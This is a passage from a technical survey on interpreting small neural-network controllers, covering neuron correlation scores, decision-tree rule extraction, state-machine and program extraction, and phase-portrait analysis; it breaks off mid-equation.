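Flying involves more behaviours to tell apart than lane keeping. *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies* (2022) trained NCPs to fly to a goal and to avoid moving obstacles. The researchers interpreted the controllers at the level of neurons and argue that having few neurons gives a more robust understanding of why the aircraft acts as it does. They also see a use in parallel autonomy, where a person and an automatic controller work on the same problem in the same environment. A pilot sharing control would benefit from knowing whether the controller is turning towards the goal or away from an obstacle.

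The researchers then moved a controller to a small commercial drone, the DJI Tello. The network took up 200 kilobytes and ran in real time on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very cheap computer. This small size is practical but has little to do with interpretability, since an opaque network of the same size would run on the same computer. At four bytes per number, 200 kilobytes can also hold about 50,000 numbers, far more than anybody could read. The drone task tests neuron-level interpretation better than lane keeping does because it has at least two objectives that can conflict. If one neuron responds to obstacles and another to the goal, an experimenter can move the obstacle but not the goal and see which neuron changes.

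### Nine cell types on the same road

The studies so far either examined one kind of neuron or compared networks of different sizes. In February 2026, Farsang and Grosu published a comparison of nine cell types. They put each type in a fully connected controller of 19 neurons that took its input from the same kind of convolutional encoder. They trained every controller three times on recordings of human driving in summer and winter. Each controller then drove one kilometre in each season in a simulator that generates new camera views as the car's position changes.

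The comparison includes three gated units: the LSTM, the GRU and the minimal gated unit (MGU), which merges the GRU's two gates into one. It also includes the CT-RNN, the LTC neuron, the LRC and a new cell called the LC, which is a CT-RNN with a changing capacitance. The LRC and LC each have two versions, one with a curve per neuron and the other with a curve per synapse.

Farsang and Grosu ignored the sign of each neuron's correlation with the steering output, so a neuron whose activity falls in left bends counts as much as one whose activity rises. They then averaged the correlations over all neurons and runs. The table below matches the correlations to the cells in the order the study lists its losses.

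| Cell | Correlation, summer | Correlation, winter | Validation loss | Loss weighted towards bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.145 | 0.011 |
| GRU | 0.395 | 0.368 | 0.146 | 0.012 |
| MGU | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.145 | 0.013 |
| CT-RNN | 0.390 | 0.315 | 0.218 | 0.018 |
| LTC | 0.666 | 0.662 | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| LC, curve per neuron | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.173 | 0.015 |
| LC, curve per synapse | 0.462 | 0.533 | 0.163 | 0.015 |
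| LRC, curve per neuron | 0.652 | 0.693 | 0.139 | 0.011 |
| LRC, curve per synapse | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.142 | 0.011 |

This order gives plain LTC a summer correlation of 0.666, close to the 0.66 that Farsang and colleagues measured in 2024 for a fully connected LTC network of the same size. The order also fits the drawings of individual neurons in the 2026 study, where the activity of LTC and LRC neurons follows the road smoothly and the activity of the other cells is more scattered.

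Farsang and Grosu conclude that LRC cells are the most interpretable, with correlations more than 1.5 times as high as the other models'. In both seasons, that ratio holds only against the GRU, MGU and CT-RNN. The older LTC neuron does as well as the LRC in summer, and in winter the best LRC's correlation is 0.10 higher. The correlations of individual neurons vary by about 0.25 around their average. The winter difference would be only about twice its standard error even if all 57 neurons from the three runs were independent, which neurons from the same network are not. The difference may be real, but three runs are too few to tell.

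The chemical synapse raises the correlation more than the changing capacitance does. Replacing the CT-RNN with the LTC neuron raises it by 0.28 in summer and 0.35 in winter, while adding a changing capacitance to the CT-RNN raises it by only about 0.1. Giving each synapse its own curve helps both the LC and the LRC in winter but neither in summer.

Wiring also matters. In the 2024 study, an ordinary CT-RNN with 19 neurons and sparse wiring had a summer correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.39 for the fully connected CT-RNN here. The two studies may differ in other details, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a designer can get neurons that follow the road either by using chemical synapses or by removing connections. The sparse CT-RNN needs far fewer parameters.

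Farsang and Grosu tested robustness by adding random noise with a variance of 0.1 or 0.2 to the camera images. They compared 1,600 pairs of clean and noisy saliency maps using the structural similarity index. The LRC maps changed least. The LRC version with a curve per synapse was the most stable in summer and about equal to the other LRC version in winter. The LC maps were no more stable than those of the gated units. In winter, the gated units' maps also highlighted irrelevant areas away from the road. These maps describe the encoders, so they do not help identify what any of the 19 neurons does.

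### Does adding neurons make a network harder to read?

Farsang and Grosu kept every controller at 19 neurons because, to their surprise, the gated units and LC cells had become less interpretable when given more neurons to match the LRC's parameter count. This bears directly on the case for small networks, but they don't report how many neurons the larger networks had or how far the scores fell. The closest published numbers are for the CT-RNN. With sparse wiring, enlarging it from 19 to 64 neurons lowered the summer correlation from 0.65 to 0.57 in the 2024 study. With full wiring, the correlation was 0.39 for 19 neurons in 2026 and 0.40 for 64 neurons in 2024. The number of neurons thus had a small effect with sparse wiring and almost none with full wiring, and the wiring had a bigger effect at both sizes.

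Farsang and Grosu's explanation, that having few neurons forces each one to be more meaningful, also needs a separate test. A lower average correlation does not confirm it, because additional neurons that do something unrelated to the road also lower the average. Publishing every neuron's correlation would show whether the original 19 kinds of activity were still present.

### What the correlation score rewards

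A neuron that exactly copies the steering output gets the highest possible score of 1, so a network's average is highest when its neurons are most redundant. Specialised neurons score lower. In the imaginary controller with one neuron each for left bends, straights and right bends, suppose the steering output is −1 on left bends, 0 on straights and 1 on right bends. The neurons for left and right bends each have a correlation of 0.87 with the output, ignoring the sign. The neuron for straights has a correlation of 0, although its role is just as clear. The average is 0.58, lower than for the LTC neuron or either LRC in the experiment.

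In the 2026 study, the LSTM's validation loss is almost as low as the LRC's, and its loss in bends is the same, but its neurons follow the road much less closely. Those neurons may be tracking something else useful, such as the car's distance from the middle of the lane, or they may contribute very little. In either case the correlation score is low, which counts as a lack of interpretability.

The score is still useful, because a network in which no neuron's activity follows the road would be hard to start interpreting. But to measure whether neurons have distinct roles, an analyst needs to compare their activity with several named quantities, such as the curve of the road, the car's position in the lane and its heading. The network should score well only if different neurons track different quantities. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*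 attempts something similar with scores based on decision trees, which describe each neuron's activity by explicit conditions on the state of the car or robot.

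## Extracting rules and programs

Wang, Xiao and colleagues at MIT use decision trees to turn a neuron's activity into logical rules (*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, preprint 2022, robotics conference 2023). Other researchers have converted whole recurrent networks into state machines or computer programs. These can reproduce a network exactly only if its memory consists of separate states rather than smoothly varying numbers.

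### From activity to rules

Wang and colleagues treat each neuron separately:

1. Run the trained controller and record the neuron's activity at every time step, together with the state of the world, such as the car's speed and its distance from the middle of the lane.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the activity from the state. Each decision path, from the root of the tree to a leaf, ends in one predicted activity.
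3. Train a classifier that works in the opposite direction, from activity to decision path.
4. Write each path as a logical rule by joining its conditions with "and".

Step 3 is useful once the robot is at work, when its exact position may be unknown but a computer can always record the neuron's activity. To keep the rules short, Wang and colleagues limit each path to three conditions, so a tree has at most eight paths. They also require every leaf to hold at least 10% of the recorded time steps.

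Their simplest task is to balance a pendulum upright. The state has two variables, the angle $\theta$, which is 0 when the pendulum points straight up, and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$, which is positive when it swings clockwise. The NCP for this task has 10 interneurons, 4 command neurons and 1 motor neuron. These are the published rules for command neuron 3, in radians and radians per second:

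| Path | Rule | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\dot\theta \le -0.33$ | Swinging anticlockwise |
| 1 | $-0.33 < \dot\theta \le 0.44$ | Nearly still |
| 2 | $\dot\theta > 0.44$ and $\theta \le -1.31$ | Swinging clockwise, low on one side |
| 3 | $\dot\theta > 0.44$ and $-1.31 < \theta \le 1.44$ | Swinging clockwise, high up |
| 4 | $\dot\theta > 0.44$ and $\theta > 1.44$ | Swinging clockwise, low on the other side |

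Suppose the pendulum is at $\theta = 0.5$ and $\dot\theta = 1$. The velocity is above 0.44 and the angle is between −1.31 and 1.44, so path 3 applies. In this state, the rules for the other command neurons are $\dot\theta > 0.33$ for neuron 0, $\theta > 0.27$ for neuron 1, and $\dot\theta \le 4.80$ and $-1.27 < \theta \le 1.66$ for neuron 2. Together, the activities of the four neurons narrow the state of the pendulum to a fairly small region, where the angle is between 0.27 and 1.44 (about 15 to 83 degrees from upright) and the velocity is between 0.44 and 4.80.

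These rules describe what each neuron responds to, but not the torque that the controller applies. An analyst still has to examine the connections to the motor neuron to find out what the controller does in response.

Inferring the path from the activity can also fail even when the tree is good. If the tree predicts an activity of 0.30 for path 2 and 0.32 for path 4, a measured activity of 0.31 does not show on which side the pendulum is hanging.

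### Three scores for a set of rules

Wang and colleagues use the trees to score whole networks. In their formulas, $z_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $P_k$ indicates whether path $k$ applies, $N$ is the number of neurons, $K_i$ is the number of paths for neuron $i$, and $K$ is the number of paths for all neurons together.

The variance score measures how much a neuron's activity changes while the same path applies:

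$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_k \operatorname{Var}\left[\frac{z_i}{Z_i}\,\Big|\,P_k\right]$$

Here $Z_i$ rescales the activity by the neuron's range. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.024, typical for the pendulum, means that the activity within a path has a standard deviation of about 15% of the neuron's range.

The mutual information gap measures whether one neuron stands out for each path. Mutual information, $I[z;P]$, is the amount by which knowing the activity reduces uncertainty about the path. The entropy $H[P]$ is the whole uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a path that applies half of the time. The gap is

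$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{H[P_k]}\Big(I[z_{i^*};P_k] - \max_{j\neq i^*}\big(I[z_j;P_k] - I[z_j;P_k;P_{k_j}]\big)\Big)$$

where $i^*$ is the most informative neuron for path $k$, and $k_j$ is the path about which neuron $j$ is most informative. If neuron A carries 0.9 bits about a path that applies half of the time and neuron B carries 0.3, the gap is 0.6 before the correction in the last term.

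Wang and colleagues added the correction because paths can overlap. A neuron that responds to "moving forward fast" also carries some information about "moving forward slowly", and they did not want to penalise this. But the correction also removes the penalty for redundancy. Suppose neuron B is a copy of neuron A, and each has one path for positive angles and one for all others. Neither stands out, so the gap should be 0. However, B's best path is the same as A's, so the correction subtracts everything B contributes and the gap becomes 0.9. A high gap is therefore weaker evidence of a division of labour than it seems.

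Modularity measures whether each neuron specialises in one path:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*}\big(I[z_i;P_k] - I[z_i;P_k;P_{k^*}]\big)^2}{(K-1)\,I[z_i;P_{k^*}]^2}\right)$$

Here $k^*$ is the neuron's best path. Consider a neuron with 0.8 bits about its best path, 0.4 bits about each of two others after the correction, and none about another eight. Its modularity is 0.95, even though it carries a good deal of information about three paths. Averaging over many irrelevant paths pushes every score towards 1, and all the networks in the study scored between 0.90 and 0.99.

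### Results on three tasks

Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of network on the pendulum, HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) and simulated driving from camera images. They extracted rules for 4, 10 and 8 neurons respectively. Besides the three scores, they counted the paths per neuron and the conditions per path, because an earlier study with people had linked shorter rules to faster answers.

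| Network | Pendulum: gap | Pendulum: paths | HalfCheetah: gap | HalfCheetah: paths | Driving: gap | Driving: paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.365 | 3.45 | 0.216 | 3.94 | 0.390 | 4.12 |
| Feedforward | 0.301 | 5.00 | 0.182 | 5.66 | 0.135 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.276 | 4.90 | 0.183 | 5.78 | 0.161 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | 4.75 | 0.145 | 5.62 | 0.195 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.306 | 4.90 | 0.188 | 6.00 | 0.159 | 5.25 |
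| CfC | 0.289 | 4.70 | 0.160 | 5.94 | 0.139 | 5.50 |

The clearest result is that the NCP had shorter rules than the feedforward network on HalfCheetah, with 3.94 paths per neuron compared with 5.66. The standard deviations over five training runs were 0.25 and 0.46. Even with these shorter rules, the NCP had the highest average reward on that task, 5,823. Its lead in the information gap is less certain, because the ODE-RNN's gap of 0.188 is within one standard deviation of the NCP's 0.216.

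In driving, the NCP's gap was twice the LSTM's. The GRU's explanations were slightly shorter than the NCP's, however, with 3.88 paths of 1.94 conditions each compared with 4.12 paths of 2.00. Wang and colleagues give no spread for the driving results. The ODE-RNN covered only 42% of the track without a crash, so its rules describe a network that had not learned to drive.

The other two scores separate the networks less well. The LSTM had a lower variance than the NCP on the pendulum, and the LSTM and GRU both had higher modularity in driving. The results also depend on the tree settings. When Wang and colleagues raised the minimum leaf size on the pendulum from 10% to 20% of the data, the feedforward network's gap rose to 0.380 and the NCP's fell to 0.343, which reversed their order.

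Wang and colleagues recommend the gap over the other scores because it agreed best with the length of the explanations. In driving, its rank correlation with the number of conditions per path was 0.77. That correlation was calculated from six networks, and about one in twenty random orderings would give one at least as high. Both quantities also come from the same trees, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that a person would understand the network.

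The comparison also uses different parts of different networks. For the NCP, Wang and colleagues used the command neurons, which drive a further layer of motor neurons. For the feedforward network they used the last layer before the output, and for the others they used the recurrent state. They gave the other networks an extra layer to match the NCP's interneurons, which makes the sizes comparable. But the NCP's sparse wiring alone could produce shorter rules, because each command neuron receives only part of the previous layer's output. The study includes no sparse GRU or CT-RNN to check this.

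The rules for single neurons are more interesting than the averages. On HalfCheetah, command neuron 7 followed the phases of the runner's stride, mainly through the angle of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin. Command neuron 3 had two paths that Wang and colleagues interpret as touching down too early and flipping forwards. They checked this against the distance the runner covered. After early touchdown, the reward for forward movement in the next step was 5.4, compared with 6.2 otherwise. After a forward flip, it fell from 7.1 to 5.0 three steps later, while at other times it rose from 5.4 to 6.7. An activity of −0.914 or less marked the flipping path, so a monitor could use this threshold as a warning. However, each leaf holds at least a tenth of the time steps, so the flipping path probably includes many ordinary strides, and a rare emergency cannot get its own path.

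### When the rules fail

People choose the states that the decision tree can use in its rules. For driving, these were the car's speed and heading, its sideways and lengthwise deviation, its heading error and the curvature of the road. If a neuron responds to the shadows of trees, the rules can't include shadows, so the decision tree will either find no useful condition or use one that happens to coincide with the shadows, such as a particular bend. The first failure is visible, and one command neuron in the driving NCP did produce a decision tree without branches. Such a tree explains nothing about the neuron, but it still lowers the average length of the explanations. The second failure is harder to notice without a test on another road.

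Each rule also covers a single time step, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If a neuron's activity also depends on the past, the tree has to put moments with different activities in the same leaf, which raises the variance within that leaf. Adding the states of the last few steps would help but would lengthen the rules.

Wang and colleagues tested the classifier by using it to recover a path from each activity and calculating the share of the path's conditions that the true state met. On the pendulum, the share was 0.47 for the NCP and between 0.24 and 0.30 for the other networks. In driving, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.62, and the GRU scored slightly higher than the NCP. At these rates, someone who read the rules off the neurons alone would often be wrong about the state of the car.

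The lowest figures look too low, though, because always naming the more common path for a neuron with two paths would be right at least half the time. The printed formula may explain this. It counts a condition as met whenever the state is at or below the threshold, so it scores every "greater than" condition the wrong way round. If the researchers computed the score as printed, the classifier may be better than it appears.

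Some of the published rules consist only of the word "conflict", meaning that their conditions contradict each other. A fitted tree cannot contain such a path, because every leaf must receive some data, so the contradictions probably come from rounding. For example, if a pendulum spends many time steps at almost the same angle, the tree can have a leaf for angles between −0.071 and −0.069, and both limits round to −0.07.

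### Turning a whole network into a state machine

Rules that describe a single time step leave out the network's memory, which a finite-state machine can represent. It has a list of states, a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and an output for each state. For example, a machine that reads a stream of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd needs only two states, "even" and "odd". An input of 1 switches between them, and an input of 0 leaves the state unchanged.

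A recurrent network trained on this task has a hidden state of continuous numbers, so an analyst has to decide which hidden states count as the same. For this, van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use a simple procedure:

1. Record the hidden state before any input. This is the machine's initial state.
2. Give the network each possible input and record the new hidden state and the output.
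3. If the new hidden state lies within a small distance of one already on the list, treat the two as one state.
4. Repeat from every new state until no more appear.

Merging two identical hidden states is always safe, because the network responds to all later inputs the same way from either one. Merging two states that are only close is safe only if the network does not magnify the difference between them. A difference of 0.001 that doubles at every step exceeds 1 after ten steps. The extracted machine would then match the network on short sequences but not on long ones, so the test sequences should be much longer than those used to extract the machine.

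Van Rossem and Saxe applied the procedure to a network of 100 ordinary recurrent neurons throughout its training on all sequences of up to ten digits. The extracted machine started with few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every sequence, which amounts to memorising the training data. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they continued merging until the machine was finite. At that moment the network became correct on sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000 digits.

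Their explanation is that nearby hidden states affect each other's training. Suppose two sequences lead to similar hidden states and require the same outputs, but the network is right about only one of them. Moving the wrong hidden state towards the right one reduces the error, because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. In a simplified model, they derive that two states merge if they require the same outputs after every continuation and

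$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the network, $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data and $n$ the length of the shortest one, and $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two sequences. $G$ is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step. It is below 1 when the initial weights are small, so merging requires small initial weights, enough data and sufficiently long sequences. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged did agree on every later output.

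With too little data or large initial weights, the network still fitted its training data perfectly but was no better than guessing on sequences of 100 digits. One could detect this failure from the extracted machine, which remained a tree, but not from the training error.

Even the successful network had many more states than the two it needed. A standard algorithm reduces such a machine by merging states that give the same outputs for every possible future input, and here it produced exactly the two-state machine. Two networks may therefore learn different machines for the same task, so an analyst should reduce both before comparing them.

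### State machines for controllers

A controller with a camera has too many possible inputs to list. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) therefore made parts of the trained network discrete. They trained one small network to compress the hidden state into units that could only be −1, 0 or 1 and then reconstruct it, and a second to do the same for the image features. They inserted both into the controller and trained it further if its performance had dropped. The combinations of values that occurred during play became the states and inputs of a finite-state machine. A reduced version with three memory states and ten inputs played the video game Pong perfectly.

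In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found even machines with three states hard to interpret, because the reduction merges states whenever the choice of actions permits it, even if the situations look entirely different to a person. They therefore went back to the full machine, which had 383 states for one Pong network, and simplified only the drawing. For example, they replaced a chain of states that always follow one another with a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the image.

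They then removed all but one branch at every decision point. The score did not drop in any of the seven Atari games they tested. The controllers had learned a fixed sequence of moves, which worked without the screen because the games always ran the same way. A saliency map of such a controller may highlight the ball, wrongly suggesting that the controller uses it to choose its moves.

The method worked less well on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task that varies more from run to run. One machine had 1,389 states, and pruning removed only 19 of its 249 decision points. Reducing it to 19 states lowered the score from 205 to 147. A reduced machine should behave like the original, so the recorded runs probably missed some combinations of state and input, which the reduction filled in arbitrarily. A long list of decision points and a falling score are both signs that a small machine does not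 describe the controller.

### From a state machine to code

A table of states can still be long. MIPS, a system that Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed at MIT, replaces the table with formulas and writes them out as a Python program. It works in four stages:

1. Train recurrent networks of various sizes and keep the smallest that solves the task without errors.
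2. Change the coordinates of the hidden state so that the weights become as simple as possible, without changing what the network computes.
3. Look for clusters or a regular grid among the hidden states, and translate them into bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the resulting table.

For example, the third stage might be applied to a network with one neuron whose hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so each value can be written as 0.2 plus 1.5 times a whole number (1, 2, 4 or 5), and the neuron stores that whole number.

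When Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS translated into two bits, an output $a$ and a carry $b$. With $c$ and $d$ for the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted program computes

$$a_{\text{new}} = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 1 and 1, the program starts with a carry of 0 and gets an output of 0 and a carry of 1. The next digits are both 0, so the output is 1. Reading from the last digit to the first, the result is 10, which is binary for two. This is the method that children learn for adding on paper, and MIPS recovered it from the network without any human code as a model.

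MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, solved 30 when given two example lists, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The comparison is dated because language models have become far more capable since. Michaud and colleagues had removed every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half of the networks even though each had learned its task perfectly. The solved tasks also include close variants. Six are sums of the last few numbers, and another six repeat a number from up to five steps earlier. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7.

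Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In some networks the hidden states almost form a grid, but noise puts a few wrong numbers into the table, and no short formula fits. Other networks compute with continuous quantities, as happened in tasks that involve finding the most frequent number so far. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), reports that loosening the threshold for recognising a grid from 0.01 to 0.1 gave the same results.

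These failures are easy to overlook because MIPS always returns a program. If it finds no formula within its time limit, it inserts a placeholder, and the program runs but gives wrong answers. A user therefore has to compare the program with the network on new inputs. MIPS is also limited by the number of clusters because it tries every way of assigning them to bits, which means 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

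### Programs and single neurons

One of the MIPS examples is relevant to whether networks with few neurons are easy to interpret. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add up the last five numbers. After the change of coordinates, the extracted program stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. Without the change, the program starts from values such as 198 and 483 and updates its variables by formulas such as $-b + c + 190$. Both programs compute the same sums, but the purpose of the second is hard to guess from its variables.

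The networks usually store integers in this mixed form, so one neuron carries parts of several numbers and its activity alone has no simple meaning. Mixing need not change what an ordinary network computes, because the weighted sums before and after the hidden state can undo it. In an LTC network, however, each voltage passes through its own curves before it reaches another neuron, so mixing the voltages would change the computation. This is a reason to examine LTC neurons one at a time, though training can still produce neurons that respond to several things at once.

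State machines and MIPS are a poor match for a steering controller, whose inputs and outputs vary continuously. Dividing each of six command neurons' activity into ten levels would give a million possible states, and the steering would still jump between fixed angles. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses part of this problem with machines that accept continuous inputs, and compares them with earlier methods on small artificial languages. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that networks that process continuous data may need a different mathematical description.

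## Analysing the whole network as a dynamical system

Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change over time according to a rule, suits a steering controller better than a table of separate states does. An analyst treats the hidden state as a point with one coordinate per neuron and studies how the point moves.

With one neuron, the hidden state moves along a line, and for any given input a single curve shows its speed and direction everywhere. For two neurons, the drawing is a plane covered with arrows, and for three it is a three-dimensional plot that can be rotated on a screen. These drawings cover every possible hidden state, including those that never occurred in a recording. With four or more neurons, any drawing has to leave out or merge some coordinates.

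### From equations to a phase portrait

The procedure is the same for any number of neurons:

1. Hold the input constant.
2. Find the fixed points, where the rate of change is zero.
3. Linearise the equations around each fixed point, which means replacing them with a linear approximation that is accurate for small disturbances.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the approximation, which are the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink. If all are negative, the network returns to the fixed point, which is therefore stable. If any is positive, some disturbances grow. Complex eigenvalues mean that the state circles the fixed point, and their real part determines whether it spirals inwards or outwards.
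5. Draw the paths that lead towards, away from and between the fixed points. This drawing is the phase portrait. Repeat for other inputs.

Take a single neuron with a time constant of 1 second, an input $I$, a connection of strength $w$ to itself and the hyperbolic tangent as its fixed curve:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \tanh(wh + I)$$

The eigenvalue at a fixed point $h$ is $-1 + w(1 - h^2)$. Without input, $h = 0$ is always a fixed point. If $w = 0.5$, it is the only one, and its eigenvalue of −0.5 makes it stable. If $w = 2$, its eigenvalue is +1, which makes it unstable, and there are two other fixed points at −0.96 and 0.96, both stable with an eigenvalue of about −0.83. The change from one stable state to two happens at $w = 1$.

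With $w = 2$, the neuron can store one bit, like the self-exciting neurons in the hand-wired circuits. An input of 0.3 only moves the lower fixed point from −0.96 to −0.91, but an input above 0.53 removes it. An input of 1 moves the neuron from −0.96 past 0 in 2.2 seconds, so if the input lasts three seconds, the neuron settles at 0.96 and stays there after the input ends. *The dynamics of neural activation variables* (2015), an analysis of such neurons for robot designers, concludes that simple connections between a few of them are enough to build a system that makes decisions.

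Two neurons can also oscillate, for example when each has a self-connection of 1.5, neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a strength of 2, and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 equally strongly. The eigenvalues at zero are $0.5 \pm 2i$, so the state spirals outwards. It cannot leave the square between −1 and 1, and there is no other fixed point to settle at, so it ends up circling indefinitely.

Randall Beer's 1995 analysis of one- and two-neuron networks often gives formulas that predict how their behaviour changes with the weights. He had only a few specific results for larger networks, which shows how quickly a complete analysis becomes difficult.

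Holding the input constant is reasonable if the network settles much faster than its input changes. The driving controller receives about 30 frames per second, so a neuron with a time constant of one second doesn't reach its fixed point before the next frame moves that point. The portrait for each frame therefore shows where the controller is heading at that moment, but not where it will end up.

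### Tiny networks that imitate animals and people

The most thorough use of phase portraits on very small networks comes from cognitive science. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks, often with only one to four units, to the choices of individual animals and people. They then examined the networks to find the strategies behind those choices.

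Their simplest task is reversal learning. A monkey repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In each block of 80 trials, the two probabilities swap without warning between trials 30 and 50. The network receives the monkey's last choice and its outcome, and outputs the probability that the monkey will choose each option on the next trial.

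Ji-An and colleagues used GRUs, whose only state is the activations of their units, so a network with two units has two state variables. An LSTM would have more state variables than units because each unit also has a cell value.

The researchers compared the networks with more than 30 standard cognitive models. Some of these come from reinforcement learning and keep a running estimate of each option's value. Others use Bayesian inference and track the probability that one option is currently better. The cognitive models have 2 to 10 parameters, whereas networks with one or two units have 40 to 80. To keep the extra parameters from giving the networks an unfair advantage, they scored every model on trials they had not used to fit it.

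The networks predicted the animals' choices better than the cognitive models in every dataset. Two units were best for the two monkeys. Four rats did a two-stage task, in which each choice makes one of two places more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and two units predicted their choices about as well as any larger number. Seventeen mice did a version in which the link between choices and places sometimes reversed, and four units were best for them. A network always outperformed every cognitive model that had as many variables as the network had units, though Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements are small.

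They also tested the networks on simulated learners whose strategies they knew. The networks predicted these learners' choices as well as the true models did, and the best network had the same number of variables as the true model. The number of units a network needs is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many quantities a learner keeps track of.

The results for people are less clear. Each person did only 150 to 200 trials, but a network fitted to one subject needs between 500 and 3,000 to outperform the cognitive models. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everybody's choices and used its predictions to train a small network for each person. For one representative mouse, this method cut the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, too many to draw completely, although networks with two to four units still outperformed cognitive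 models of the same size. In UC San Diego's *How Do We Reach Decisions*, Mattar calls the networks "small enough to be understood", but this describes the networks for animals better than those for people.

For their one-unit networks, the researchers used a more expressive GRU with separate weights for each combination of choice and outcome. It consistently outperformed the ordinary GRU in one-unit networks, but the two performed similarly with two or more units. A more expressive unit thus seems to provide part of what a second unit would add.

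### What the portraits revealed

For a network with one variable, Ji-An and colleagues describe the state by the logit, $L$, the logarithm of the ratio of option 1's probability to option 2's. A logit of 0 means indifference, and a logit of 3 means a 95% chance of choosing option 1. The portrait plots the change in $L$ after a trial against its current value, with one curve for each combination of choice and outcome. Reversal learning has four such combinations, so four curves describe the whole network.

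A simple reinforcement learner shows how to read the curves. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a suitable scale, the changes are

$$\Delta L = \begin{cases} 0.3\,(3 - L) & \text{after a reward for option 1}\\ -0.3\,(3 + L) & \text{after a reward for option 2}\\ -0.3\,L & \text{after no reward} \end{cases}$$

Each curve is a straight line that crosses zero at a fixed point, the preference the learner would reach if the same trial repeated forever. The fixed points are 3, −3 and 0. An unexpected reward has a large effect, since a reward for option 1 raises the logit by 1.5 when $L = -2$ but only by 0.3 when $L = 2$. For a Bayesian learner, by contrast, an unexpected reward changes a strong preference only slightly, and an unrewarded choice has the same effect as a reward for the other option, so no curve leads to indifference.

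The one-unit network fitted to a monkey mostly resembled a reinforcement learning model. Unrewarded trials moved it towards indifference, and unexpected rewards had large effects. But its curves were bent, meaning the learning rate depended on the monkey's current preference. Its fixed points were also asymmetric, showing a bias towards one option that appeared only after rewards. None of the cognitive models had either the bent curves or the asymmetry.

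The two-unit network revealed a stranger pattern. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero:

$$Q_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{chosen}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{other}} - Q_{\text{chosen}})$$

Suppose the monkey chooses an option worth 0.2 over one worth 0.8 and gets nothing. With $\alpha = 0.25$, an ordinary reinforcement learner would lower the chosen option's value to 0.15. This rule raises it to 0.35, so the failure makes the poor option more attractive.

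Ji-An and colleagues tested this reading by building it into a conventional model with four parameters. That model predicted the monkey's choices better than models in which values decay to zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is stronger evidence than most explanations of driving controllers have, because a short rule taken from the portrait reproduces nearly all of the network's predictive success. The result doesn't show that the monkey's brain stores two such values.

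In the two-stage task, networks fitted to several rats and mice became indifferent when a reward followed an unusual transition. No cognitive model behaved this way, and the effect was stronger in animals that did better at the task (correlation 0.62).

Portraits can also reveal that a variable is missing. The researchers trained another network to earn as many rewards as possible in the two-stage task. Its portrait looked much more like that of a Bayesian learner, although earlier work had interpreted such networks as planning with a model of the task. The one difference was that the same logit and input could lead to several slightly different changes, which showed up as parallel lines. If the logit described the state completely, each combination would lead to exactly one change, so the network must have kept some further information about its past inputs.

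The method suits these tasks unusually well because their inputs are named variables that take few values. Even so, the two-stage task has eight combinations of choice, place and outcome. For tasks with many inputs, Ji-An and colleagues summarise each curve by its fixed point, and for networks with more than two variables, they fit a linear regression to the changes in those variables. Both methods are approximations, and analysing a controller with 32 continuous features would require them from the start.

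### Dividing the state space into labelled regions

Finding fixed points usually takes a numerical search that may miss some. Almost-linear recurrent networks avoid this problem by restricting where the nonlinearity can occur. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, introduced them for learning the rule behind a recorded series of measurements. If $z_t$ lists the values of all the units at step $t$, the network computes

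$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\phi(z_{t-1}) + b$$

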